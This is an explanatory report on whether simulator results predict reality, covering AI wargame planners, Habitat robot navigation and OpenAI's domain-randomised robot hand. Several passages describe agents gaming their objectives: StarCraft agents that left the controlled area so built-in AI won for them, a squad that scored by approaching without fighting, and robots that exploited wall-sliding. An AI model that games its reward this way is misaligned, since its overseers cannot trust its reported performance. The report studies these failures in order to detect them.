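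The exploit would not have been apparent from the casualty figures. If Blue's tanks could cross the wadi anywhere, they could avoid the defended crossings and attack Red from an unexpected side. Blue would lose few units and Red would lose many, as could also happen if Blue were commanded well. Since the exploit appeared in early experiments, the researchers had presumably dealt with it before the final runs, but a subtler fault could have remained without being apparent from the final figures.

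A very large improvement is a reason to check more carefully for a simulator fault. Suppose that 20 of every 100 trained commanders rely on a fault, and that a tenfold cut in losses appears in 60 per cent of those 20 but only 10 per cent of the other 80. Then 12 commanders that rely on a fault and 8 that do not would show the cut, so a commander with such a result would more likely than not rely on a fault. The true proportions are unknown, but the conclusion holds whenever faults produce very large gains much more often than skill does. That is plausible if the doctrine is already fairly good.

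The comparison also favoured the trained commander because its training had adjusted it to OpSim and TigerClaw, while the rules followed doctrine, which has to serve many kinds of terrain and enemy. A battle on an unfamiliar map would have been a fairer test, and one in a different simulator fairer still. Goecks and colleagues recommend training on varied terrain and forces, but say the right amount of variety is an open question.

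Holding back vulnerable units may be a sound strategy, and many officers would recognize it, but it still needs checking. Suppose the units held back include scouts, and the real valley contains mines that the simulator leaves out. Keeping the scouts in the rear would do no harm in the simulator, but in the real valley, with no scouts ahead to find the mines, the tanks would drive over them. A reviewer watching a replay would see nothing wrong, because the tanks would be leading an attack over ground they can cross.

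Black and Darken (2024), who work on AI for wargaming at the Naval Postgraduate School, call winning games "just the first step" towards showing that an AI system can give commanders useful insight. The OpSim result is that first step, and it supports testing the strategy further but not telling a brigade commander to expect a tenth of the usual losses.

Goecks and colleagues also suggest using trained agents to find faults in simulators so that developers can repair them. This avoids the sim-to-real problem, because the fault is in the simulator and the agent has demonstrated it there. An armed force could run an optimizer against each new wargame for a few days, study its strangest wins and fix the rules before using the game for advice.

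### Winning with somebody else's skill

Units in StarCraft II normally fight back automatically when an enemy comes near. For TigerClaw, the researchers changed Blue's units to attack or defend only when ordered, so Blue's results depended on its commander's decisions rather than the game's automatic behaviour.

The StarCraft agents described earlier, which left the game's built-in AI to win their battles, benefited from the lack of such a separation. Dharna and colleagues, who got the story from Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, say it happened in the first experiments with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles for testing whether separately controlled units can learn to cooperate. Running out of the controlled area was much easier to learn than fighting together. The team fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. They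 could have subtracted points for leaving instead, but if the penalty was too small, the agents might still have gained by leaving.

In this case the simulated wins were valid under the game's rules, but it was a mistake to credit them to the agents. The same mistake is easy to make in wargames with human players. Suppose an AI system's plan contains the order "secure the port", and the officers playing the subordinate commanders work out the route, the timing and the supplies. If their side wins, the result reflects the officers' skill as well as the plan. To measure the plan's contribution, the organizers could give equally good officers a one-line order and compare the results. If officers win 70 games in 100 with the full plan and 68 in 100 with the one-line order, the full plan has added very little.

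### Programmes under way in 2026

Several US military programmes now generate plans in simulation or calculate how plans would turn out. None of their public descriptions compares a plan's simulated score with its performance in the field.

AGAMOTTO is the closest successor to the TigerClaw work because it trains directly on simulated outcomes. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point for small-unit leaders, who may have only a few hours to plan. The prototype copies the leader's map into a simulator called RIDE, where a squad of about ten soldiers learns by trial and error to destroy an enemy squad of similar size. The setting is a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California.

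Corbett ran the training five times with different settings. In three runs the average reward settled between 7.75 and 8.66, but neither side suffered any casualties. In a fourth, the squad lost a soldier and killed nobody. The only run with any enemy deaths, one per attempt, had an average reward of 2.04, so anyone who chose the policy with the highest reward would have picked a squad that never killed an enemy.

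Corbett thinks training settled too early on routes that were better than similar ones but far from the best. The scoring was probably also at fault, as it was with Sims's falling towers. The squad earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy and lost only 0.0008 for each that took it farther away. An attempt could last 5,000 steps, so with one decision per step, a steady approach could earn up to 10 points. Killing ten enemy soldiers earned 9.5, including the bonus for victory. Even pacing back and forth would have earned about 3. A squad that approached and then won could have scored higher, but the scoring gave it little incentive to give up the easy points for a risky fight.

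RIDE also has structural errors. Its soldiers cannot enter buildings or take cover in them, which is a serious omission in a village, and they cannot call for artillery. Corbett plans an in-person study, but its stated purpose is to measure how much time and mental effort the tool saves leaders. A more informative trial is possible because Razish physically exists. Soldiers could carry out both the leader's plan and the AI's plan there against a live opposing force, although the exercise would still have to simulate the effect of bullets.

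SCEPTER, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, selects plans by their simulated outcomes. According to DARPA's *SCEPTER*, the software searches simplified models of a war at 10,000 to 100,000 times real speed, with up to 10,000 simulated agents. A few of the best plans then go to more detailed simulators and to human reviewers. The simplifications include replacing non-linear relationships with linear ones and letting units affect only others nearby. The second stage can catch a plan that exploits these deliberate structural errors, as long as the detailed simulator does not share them. However, a good plan that scores too low in the simplified model never reaches that stage.

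Ender's Foundry is newer and much less documented. It is one of seven priority projects in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, which the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) published in January 2026. Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May in *Written Statement for the Record* that it is a simulation environment for developing new tactics and uses data from live exercises. Exercise data could correct errors in some parameters, such as how long a battalion takes to cross a river, but it is less useful for learning how an enemy behaves under real fire.

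DARPA's *DISCORD*, the part of Ender's Foundry with a public description, is meant to combine simulation with live sensor data and give commanders a varied set of strategies that change with events. DARPA accepted proposals until July 2026. According to a contract notice that FedOps reposted, the work will last 24 months and the detailed requirements are not public, so it is too early to expect results. A varied set of strategies should be harder for an enemy to predict than a single best plan. It offers less protection against simulator errors, because strategies from one simulator can all depend on the same false assumption.

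The Air Force's WarMatrix mostly calculates outcomes and displays them to human players. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Air Force had asked industry for simulation at up to 10,000 times real speed and enemy agents trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used for robots. The system it first used in March 2026 was more modest. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 people took part in a two-week wargame in which physics-based simulation informed the adjudication and human judgement remained central. The game produced advice for the Secretary of the Air Force on what forces to build.

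August 2026 slides on the U.S. Air Force's WarMatrix also show a planned role for the system in generating courses of action, using game theory and reinforcement learning. WarMatrix would then train on simulated outcomes or use them to select courses of action, rather than only display them. According to the slides, the system cut the time needed to develop wargames and plans by 70 to 80 per cent, which does not show that its simulations are accurate.

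People can also use displayed outcomes to select a plan, by trying again after seeing each result. At the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, GenWar Sim takes a plan in ordinary English and returns a simulated outcome in about a minute. In AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, Kevin Mather, one of the project's leaders, says that its real power is letting users rewind the clock and try something else. A staff that tries 20 plans and keeps the best is exposed to simulation optimization bias even if no AI system was trained on the scores, because the staff itself has optimized the plan against the simulator.

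GenWar Sim and WarMatrix both rely on AFSIM, a military simulation framework, so a plan that does well in both has not passed two independent tests. If an error in AFSIM makes a missile too accurate, both systems may overrate any plan that depends on that missile.

Agent Network, another of the seven priority projects, appears to work differently. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The announcement does not mention training the agents on simulated outcomes or using such outcomes to rank options, so there is no public basis for calling their advice exercise-tuned. The department promises rigorous testing but gives no results. The classification would change if developers began scoring the agents' options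 in Ender's Foundry or WarMatrix.

Real operations could supply some of the missing evidence. Stanley told Congress that AI-enabled systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and that the question was no longer whether such warfare works. His figures cover the number of targets and the speed of finding them. To test a simulator, analysts would need to compare predictions it made before the operation, such as expected losses or the enemy's next move, with what happened.

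Even a good match in Iran would be weak evidence about a war with China, which would involve different forces, terrain and commanders. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted by Losey, noted that China has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe. Niewood, the Air Force official quoted earlier, hopes that AI versions of individual commanders might help to model the fog of war. Developers could build an AI version of a Chinese commander from doctrine and exercises, but they would have no recent campaign to check its decisions against.

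## Habitat: measuring whether simulator rankings hold on a real robot

Roboticists can test a simulator by running the same policies in it and on a real machine, then comparing the scores. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues did this for Habitat, a simulator of building interiors in which virtual robots learn to navigate. The 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition for navigation software, had ranked its entries on simulated runs alone. Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether such rankings would hold on a real robot.

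### A room and its digital copy

The robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine with a camera. In each run it received the coordinates of a goal, and at each step it could turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in no more than 200 steps.

The researchers placed tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory, in an easy, a medium and a hard arrangement. They scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scan into Habitat. Every simulated run had a real counterpart with the same obstacles, starting point and goal.

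The researchers tested nine neural networks for navigation, all trained in Habitat on scans of other buildings. Some used colour images, some used a depth camera, and some estimated depth from colour images. The simulator settings used in training also differed between models. Each model made 45 runs in the laboratory and 45 in the digital copy. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

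### Reading the scatter plot

Each model becomes one point on a plot, with its simulated score on the horizontal axis and its real score on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a rising straight line, models that do better in simulation also do better on the robot. The Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC) measures how close to a line they lie. It is the standard Pearson correlation:

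SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here sᵢ and rᵢ are model i's scores in simulation and in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages across all models. A model raises the coefficient if it scores above average in both settings or below average in both. A value of 1 means that real scores rise in a perfect straight line with simulated ones, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores don't predict real ones. A negative value means that models that score better in simulation tend to score worse in reality.

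The coefficient can be high even when the sim-to-real gap is large. If three policies score 90, 80 and 70 in simulation and 60, 50 and 40 in reality, the gap is 30 points for each, but the coefficient is 1. An engineer could safely use that simulator to choose among the policies, but its scores would overstate how well they perform on the real robot.

### Sliding along walls

Under the challenge's settings, the coefficient for success was 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely, so success rates in Habitat could not separate good models from bad ones.

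Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. When a virtual robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators do this because it makes movement smoother for human users. The models learned to exploit this by driving into obstacles at an angle and sliding round them. The real LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it on contact, so the same behaviour left it stuck. A wargame has a similar fault if it automatically reroutes a convoy from a blocked road to the nearest open one with no loss of time.

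Sliding also distorted the score for path efficiency. A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, even when the robot had slid round a corner in between. Some measured paths therefore cut through walls and were shorter than any path a real robot could take.

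Kadian and colleagues then searched for the settings that gave the highest coefficient. They left the nine models unchanged and tried 22 combinations, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no random error.

| | Challenge settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
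| Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The challenge settings also had no random error, so the two columns differ only in sliding, and that one collision rule accounted for the whole improvement.

The published scores support this explanation. Under the challenge settings, the three models trained with sliding averaged 0.77 for path efficiency in simulation and 0.61 on the robot. The six trained without it averaged 0.63 and 0.55, a gap about half as large. The model that scored highest on the robot, at 0.74, also ranked first in simulation under these settings, but by only 0.01 over two models that scored 0.58 and 0.61 on the robot.

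The coefficient of 0.844 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine models on which they report the result. This is a form of simulation optimization bias. With only nine models, both coefficients are also imprecise, with rough 95 per cent ranges of about 0.4 to 0.97 for 0.844 and about −0.55 to 0.75 for 0.18. The improvement is still believable because it has a clear physical explanation.

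### Predictivity before realism

Kadian and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a simulator mainly by its predictivity, and less by how realistic it looks or how exact its physics is. Real robots never move exactly as commanded, so the researchers tried adding random error, based on measurements of a LoCoBot, when they searched for the best simulator settings. But Habitat predicted best without the added error. They suspect that the error model did not match conditions in their laboratory, which would explain why including it was worse than leaving it out.

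Realism still matters where it affects which policy wins. When the researchers deleted 5 per cent of the triangles in the scanned surfaces, the coefficient fell by 23 per cent. Wargame designers could likewise test whether each proposed detail improves the ranking of plans. A single rule about how long a port takes to reopen might improve it, even if modelling every vehicle's fuel tank does not.

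The coefficient depends on both the simulator and the policies tested. The figure of 0.844 holds for these nine models. New models might learn to exploit other faults in Habitat, which could lower the coefficient.

A later study, *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023), compared five vision networks, which turn camera images into a form that a robot's policy can use. Results on an existing simulated benchmark had a correlation coefficient of −0.475 with results on real robots. When the researchers built simulations that matched their own robots and tasks, the coefficient rose to 0.895. Each data point was one network on one task, so some of that agreement only reflects that easy tasks were easy both in simulation and on the real robots.

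The policies run on the real robots in that comparison had learned from real demonstrations. Silwal and colleagues also tested simulation-trained policies on the robots, and most failed. On a task where an arm had to reach a given position, the policies succeeded in 80 to 97 per cent of simulated attempts and in none of the real ones. The exception was navigation, where the best network succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts on the robot. A wargame could likewise be good for finding out which of two planning systems is better, yet either system could still produce bad plans if it trained in that wargame.

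### Correlations in 2026

Recent simulators often predict real-robot results better than Habitat did in 2020, at least on common tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real tasks in RoboArena, a project that tests robot policies at many sites. The Pearson correlation was 0.96, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the policies, was 0.98. There were fewer real runs for opening and closing things such as drawers, and those correlations were positive but less certain.

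*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 for eight policies in a neural-network simulator, and the correlation rose with more trials. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but with only three policies, which a random guess would rank correctly one time in six. Its simulated success rates tracked the real ones but were mostly 7 to 14 points lower.

Other results are weaker. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared five policies' results in SimplerEnv, an established simulator, with their published results on real robots. The two rankings disagreed on the equivalent of two pairs in ten, an error rate between Habitat's rates before and after sliding was switched off.

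Counting wrongly ordered pairs gives large and small errors the same weight. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore also uses mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real scores among the wrongly ordered pairs that include it, then averages those differences over all policies. For Habitat's path-efficiency scores, it is about 0.11 with sliding and 0.04 without, so the errors that remained without sliding were mostly between policies of similar quality.

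X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the correlation between simulated and real results can depend on the choice of tasks. The company ran one policy on eight tasks in reality and in simulation. For five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlation for success was 0.96. When it added three tasks that needed precise control, the correlation fell to 0.74. The correlation for a score that credits partial progress fell from 0.99 to 0.84.

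In a precision task, the robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70 per cent of real attempts but in none of the simulated ones, where a failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses and leave the policy in a situation it had never encountered. The robot's behaviour sometimes differed even when the scores were similar. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100 per cent of real attempts and 80 per cent of simulated ones, but in simulation it typically needed many tries to pick up the spoon.

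X Square Robot tested only one policy, so its correlations show whether the simulator can predict which tasks are hard, not which of two policies is better. The drop is still a warning for wargames. If a game has predicted the results of convoy escorts well, that is little evidence that it will predict the result of an amphibious landing, which depends on far more precise timing.

Small changes to the test can also alter a comparison. When Kim and colleagues used the instruction wording most common in the policies' training data, an older policy came within 1 per cent of its successor, but with other wordings the difference was 14 per cent. Anyone who ranks language models as strategic advisers should therefore repeat the scenario in several wordings before trusting the ranking.

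### What a wargame would need

To calculate the same coefficient for strategic advice, an armed force would need several advisers, a score that means the same thing in the wargame and in the real world, and a real outcome for each adviser's plan. Real outcomes are the hardest of these to get, and field exercises come closest to providing them. The same battalion could carry out nine plans on the same ground, but each run would take days instead of six minutes.

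Forecasts are easier to test than plans, because any number of advisers can forecast the same event. If nine advisers each predict where an enemy will attack, one attack is enough to score all nine. However, an adviser that forecasts well may still write plans that exploit a wargame's faults, because it has no reason to look for those faults when it is forecasting.

Without real outcomes for rival plans, analysts have to use substitutes. They can replay past campaigns, compare independently built wargames or ask experts.

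### Replaying past campaigns

Analysts can test a wargame's adjudication by replaying a campaign from the historical starting positions, with both sides making their historical moves, and checking whether the game produces roughly the historical losses. They do something similar when they fit combat models to battle data. But one match is weak evidence, because the real result may itself have been unlikely. A game that gave the actual winner a 30 per cent chance could be right, and it would take many campaigns to find out.

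Replays are much less useful for testing new advice. If the adviser recommends a move that the historical commander did not make, nobody knows what would have followed. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which uses a language model trained only on text from before a 1930 cut-off, acknowledges that any alternative history has this problem.

Language models bring the further risk that the adviser already knows how the campaign ended. A model that recommends an ambush north-east of Midway in 1942 may simply remember the battle. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) offers a partial measure, called hindsight gain, for systems that consult stored records:

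hindsight gain = (score with later records) − (score with only the records available at the time)

If an adviser scores 80 with access to later records and 65 without them, 15 points came from hindsight. This difference doesn't include hindsight the model gained in training, which is probably the larger problem for a famous battle. A model with an early training cut-off avoids that problem, but it would need a briefing on every weapon and event after that date.

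Briefings can also reveal the outcome. In *Frontier Autolab* (2026), language models ran imaginary companies through fifty years of technological change. The briefing for 1990 highlighted a 1989 proposal from the physics laboratory CERN for a system of linked documents, which became the World Wide Web. The proposal already existed, but few people in 1990 would have put it in a short briefing. A replay of May 1940 would have the same flaw if the briefing emphasized the roads through the Ardennes, the forest through which Germany attacked. In *Frontier Autolab*, the same model also ran the companies and judged them, so a high score could reflect a view of good decisions common to both roles.

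### Agreement between independent wargames

Testing a policy in a second simulator can reveal that it depends on the faults of the first. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart in one physics engine and tested them on nominally the same task in another. With one training method, policies trained in the Bullet engine averaged 182 points out of 200 there and 2.4 in MuJoCo. Policies trained in MuJoCo fell only from 199 to 112 when tested in Bullet. Both engines are simulators, so these scores don't show how well the policies would work on a real cart.

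In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) found a similar drop between two simulators of computer networks. A policy that won almost every game in the simulator it was trained in won about half in the other. Attacking or defending a network is closer to strategy than balancing a pole on a cart is, and network simulators also differ in their assumptions about what an attacker can see and do.

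A plan that fails in the second wargame needs investigation, although the second game may be the one that is wrong. Success in both is reassuring only if their faults differ. Suppose that 20 of 100 winning plans rely on faults in the first game, and that every sound plan also wins in the second. If the games share no faults, all 20 bad plans fail in the second. If the second game shares the faults that 15 of them rely on, those 15 win again, and about 16 per cent of the plans that win twice are bad. GenWar Sim and WarMatrix could share faults in this way, because both rely on AFSIM.

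### Agreement with experts

Asking experts takes little effort, and researchers who compare language models with human players in crisis games rely on similar agreement. The value of such agreement depends on how often the experts are right. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, tested this on eight real conflicts, including pay disputes, a corporate takeover and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria moved towards war over the Euphrates. He disguised the details, asked people to choose the actual decision from a list, and excluded anyone who recognized the case.

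| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 28% |
| Students using their own judgement | 31% |
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 62% |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. Before seeing the results, people interested in conflict had expected game theorists to be right 50 per cent of the time and role-players 40 per cent. Experience did not help the game theorists: those with less than five years' experience were right in 38 per cent of their forecasts, and those with more in 29 per cent. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also found that experts who used no formal method were right about a third of the time.

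Experts' predictions on problems like these are mostly guesses, so a wargame whose results matched them would not gain much support from the match. Green did not test technical matters, such as how fast a brigade can cross a river, and experts may do much better on those.

Green's study is also the closest equivalent to the Habitat experiment for conflict, because it compared several methods on one measure with known outcomes. It supports role-play for predicting what people will decide. None of its eight cases was a battle, so it does not support a wargame's casualty figures. Role-play's advantage was modest in the one dispute between armed states, where role-players were right in 90 per cent of forecasts and game theorists in 75 per cent, with ten forecasts or fewer from each group.

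### Two wargames and the war in Ukraine

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University ran a wargame of the first days of such an invasion. War on the Rocks' *The Wargame Before the War*, written by three people who ran or played the game, compares it with the first five days of the war. The main Russian advances largely matched, including the bypass of Kharkiv and the rapid advance out of Crimea. The number of air and missile strikes in the first 24 hours was also almost the same.

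In the game, Russia aimed all of those strikes at Ukraine's air force and air defences, and virtually wiped out the air force by the third day. In the war, Russia spread its strikes over more kinds of target, and Ukraine was still flying more than 30 sorties a day on the fifth day. A Ukrainian plan tuned on that game would have given the air force no role after day three.

In Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War Ukraine Fights On*, the team later described the game as "remarkably prescient" about Russia's movements. That is fair for the ground advances, but the standard was generous. The first article counts events the players only discussed as well as those that happened in the game, and the team was judging its own work. The game also stopped after three simulated days, so it could not test whether the Russian advance would last.

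The other comparison concerns a different war. RAND, a US research organization, ran wargames in 2014 and 2015 on a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. Shlapak and Johnson (2016) reported in *Outnumbered, Outranged, and Outgunned* that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga in 36 to 60 hours. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) asked in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* why Russia had done so much better in the games than in Ukraine.

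They found that the real Russian army had supply problems almost from the start, which casts doubt on a rapid advance to the Baltic capitals. Its troops had worse equipment and training than the designers had assumed. The designers also wrongly assumed that it could do on a large scale what it had done on a small one in Syria and the Donbas. This last error is easy to make in any simulator, because designers often have only small operations to measure.

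The war in Ukraine was an imperfect test of the Baltic games because Moscow expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse and did not prepare for a hard fight, whereas the games' designers assumed it would prepare seriously for a war against NATO. Gentile and colleagues warn that Russia may not misjudge its next opponent in the same way. If designers lowered Russia's performance in their games to match 2022, they would model that war better but might underrate Russia in a future one.

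## OpenAI's robot hand: training across many varied simulators

In domain randomization, roboticists train one policy across many versions of a simulator, each with randomly drawn values for parameters such as friction, weight and motor delay. They hope the policy will handle reality as if it were one more version. Wargame designers who do not know how well an army will fight can similarly run their game with many different values for its fighting ability. OpenAI tested domain randomization on a robot hand in 2018 and again, on a harder task, in 2019.

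### Turning a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to control the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand about as complex as a human one. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation, and it received a new target each time it succeeded. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

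The researchers trained the policy in MuJoCo, the physics engine also used in the hide-and-seek experiment, and they knew their model of the hand was wrong. In the simulator, motors turned the joints directly, but the real fingers are moved by tendons. The simulator also treated the fingertips as rigid, although the real ones give way under pressure.

The program drew new physical values for each simulated attempt and held them fixed throughout. The block's size varied by up to 5 per cent, friction by up to 30 per cent and weights by up to 50 per cent. Joint damping ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its usual value. The program also added noise to the position measurements and imitated effects that the simulator left out, such as slack in the motors, late commands and small random pushes on the block. For a version that tracked the block with cameras, it also varied the colours, lighting and camera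 positions.

To find out which changes mattered, the researchers trained five policies and ran each one ten times on the real hand.

| What varied in training | Median targets reached | Mean targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 | 18.8 |
| Everything except measurement noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Everything except physical values | 2 | 3.5 |
| Everything except the imitated effects | 2 | 3.5 |
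| Nothing | 0 | 1.1 |

The researchers alternated between the policies during testing, so wear on the hand should have affected them all equally. Results varied widely from trial to trial. The policy in the top row reached 50 targets in its best trial and 1 in its worst, so its lead over the policy in the second row could be luck, but its lead over the policy trained without variation is too large to be luck. The best policy averaged 43.4 targets in simulation and 18.8 on the hand, so training with variation did not close the sim-to-real gap.

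Leaving out the imitated effects hurt performance as much as leaving out all the variation in physical values. Some of these effects, such as the random pushes, did not represent any particular cause. A wargame umpire could easily imitate them by randomly delaying a convoy or losing a message, without modeling why it happened.

Some of the remaining failures came from things the researchers had not varied. The edge of an object sometimes caught in one of the real hand's screw holes, which the simulated hand did not have. With a ball, the hand completed only a few turns in a row. The researchers suspected this was because they had not varied anything that affects rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to details such as screw holes.

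### Widening the ranges automatically

The researchers had chosen the ranges manually, over months of trial and error. But when OpenAI reran the same policy in 2019, after modifying the robot hand, its average fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) therefore introduced automatic domain randomization, in which a program sets the ranges. Training starts with a single version of the simulator, based on measurements of the real hand. Suppose the friction range has since grown to between 0.9 and 1.1 times the measured value. The program sets friction to 1.1, picks the other parameters at random and records how well the policy does. After enough attempts, it averages the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program widens the range, say to 1.15. If the average is below a lower threshold, it narrows the range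 to 1.05. The program does this for both ends of every range, so the simulator gets harder only as fast as the policy improves.

The researchers summarize the width of all d ranges in one number:

H = (1/d) × Σ log(upper limit − lower limit)

A rise of 0.69 in H means the ranges have doubled in width on average. For the cube, the final H was about 1.05 higher for the automatic ranges than for the hand-chosen ones, so the automatic ranges were nearly three times as wide on average. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although the true value is always close to 9.8.

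The table gives average results for both tasks. The last column is the share of trials in which the hand fully scrambled the cube, which takes 43 movements and is as hard as solving it.

| Ranges | Block, simulation | Block, real hand | Cube movements, real hand | Full scrambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0% |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 | 0% |
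| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 20% |

The first two rows are a fair comparison because both policies had the same design and about two weeks of training each. On the block, the policy with hand-chosen ranges scored slightly higher than the other in simulation but reached only a fifth as many targets on the real hand. The simulated test used simulator versions much like the ones that policy had trained on.

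The policies in the bottom row trained for far longer and on more computers, so their results do not measure the benefit of wider ranges alone. The 20 per cent is two successes in ten trials, and the same policy got through half a scramble in six of the ten. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand only had to carry out the moves. Sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to estimate those angles from camera images instead, it completed no full scrambles.

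Akkaya and colleagues tested the neural network that judges the cube's position from camera images, training it with and without variation. The version trained without variation was more accurate on simulated images, where its error in judging how the cube was turned was 4 degrees, compared with 6.5 degrees for the version trained with variation. On real images its error was 129 degrees, too large to be useful, compared with 7.8 degrees. They did not use the real hand to test a control policy that had been trained without any variation.

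### Why the policy needed memory

A large block and a small one need different handling, but the policy isn't given the block's size. A policy without memory has to handle both the same way. OpenAI's policies had a running memory, so they could adjust based on how the block responded.

In the 2018 tests, the policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets on the real hand, and two versions without it reached 3.5 and 3. The researchers ran these tests at different times, so the comparison is less reliable than the one between kinds of variation. In a simulator that never varied, policies with and without memory did equally well, so memory helped because the world varied. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell in 80 per cent of cases from the policy's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although nobody had trained the policy to store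 this.

The cube policy adjusted in a similar way. Across 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, and the time per flip later settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled one of the hand's joints, it failed more often at first and then less often as it adapted.

In strategic advice, the counterpart of a policy with memory is a plan with signposts. Signposts are observations, chosen in advance, that trigger a change of course. "Defend the northern port" is a fixed plan, while "Hold the reserve inland, and send it north if the minesweepers go north" has a signpost. A staff that tests only fixed plans across varied scenarios will end up with a compromise that suits no scenario very well, much like a policy without memory.

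### Current practice

Domain randomization remains standard for robot hands, usually combined with other methods. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) still uses automatically set randomization ranges to train a simulated hand to turn a cube. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes in-hand manipulation as not fully solved and adds careful motor calibration. In *DexLink* (2026), policies trained only in varied simulation picked up four real objects, including two absent from training, but the test had only ten attempts per object.

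*DexSim2Real* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of well-chosen ranges more clearly. The researchers tested a robot arm and hand on six real-world tasks, including stacking blocks and pouring. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges succeeded in 45.2 per cent of attempts. The full system, which combined better ranges with touch sensors and a staged training programme, succeeded in 78.2 per cent. When the researchers put hand-chosen ranges back into the full system, success fell to 65.8 per cent, so the better ranges account for about 12 points of the improvement.

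Their system chooses ranges by showing simulated images and photographs of the real robot to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The model rates each simulated image for realism, and a search favours the settings with high ratings. A language model could similarly rate wargame scenarios for plausibility, but it would have no real data from a future war to compare them with. It would probably give higher ratings to scenarios that resemble past wars, removing some of the surprises the variation was meant to include.

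### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, ask how much a policy can lose by training across many simulators when it could have trained in the right one. They define the loss as

loss(π) = (best score any policy could get in reality) − (score of π in reality)

They call this the sim-to-real gap, but it differs from G, which compares one policy's scores in two places. Suppose there are M simulators, one of them matches reality exactly, and nobody knows which. Training finds the policy with memory that has the best average score across all M. Its loss over a task of H steps is then at most a constant times

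D × √(M³ × H × log(MH))

The diameter, D, is an upper bound on the average number of steps needed to get from any situation to any other by the best route. If a task becomes four times as long, the bound on total loss roughly doubles, so the bound on loss per step roughly halves. Over a long task, the policy can identify which world it is in and then perform almost as well as if it had that information from the start.

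At its core, the proof compares the trained policy with one that first works out which simulator it is in and then plays well, losing at most C in any of them. This second policy's losses across all M simulators add up to at most MC. The trained policy has the best average score, so its total loss is no higher. No single loss can be negative, so the trained policy's loss in the simulator that matches reality is also at most MC.

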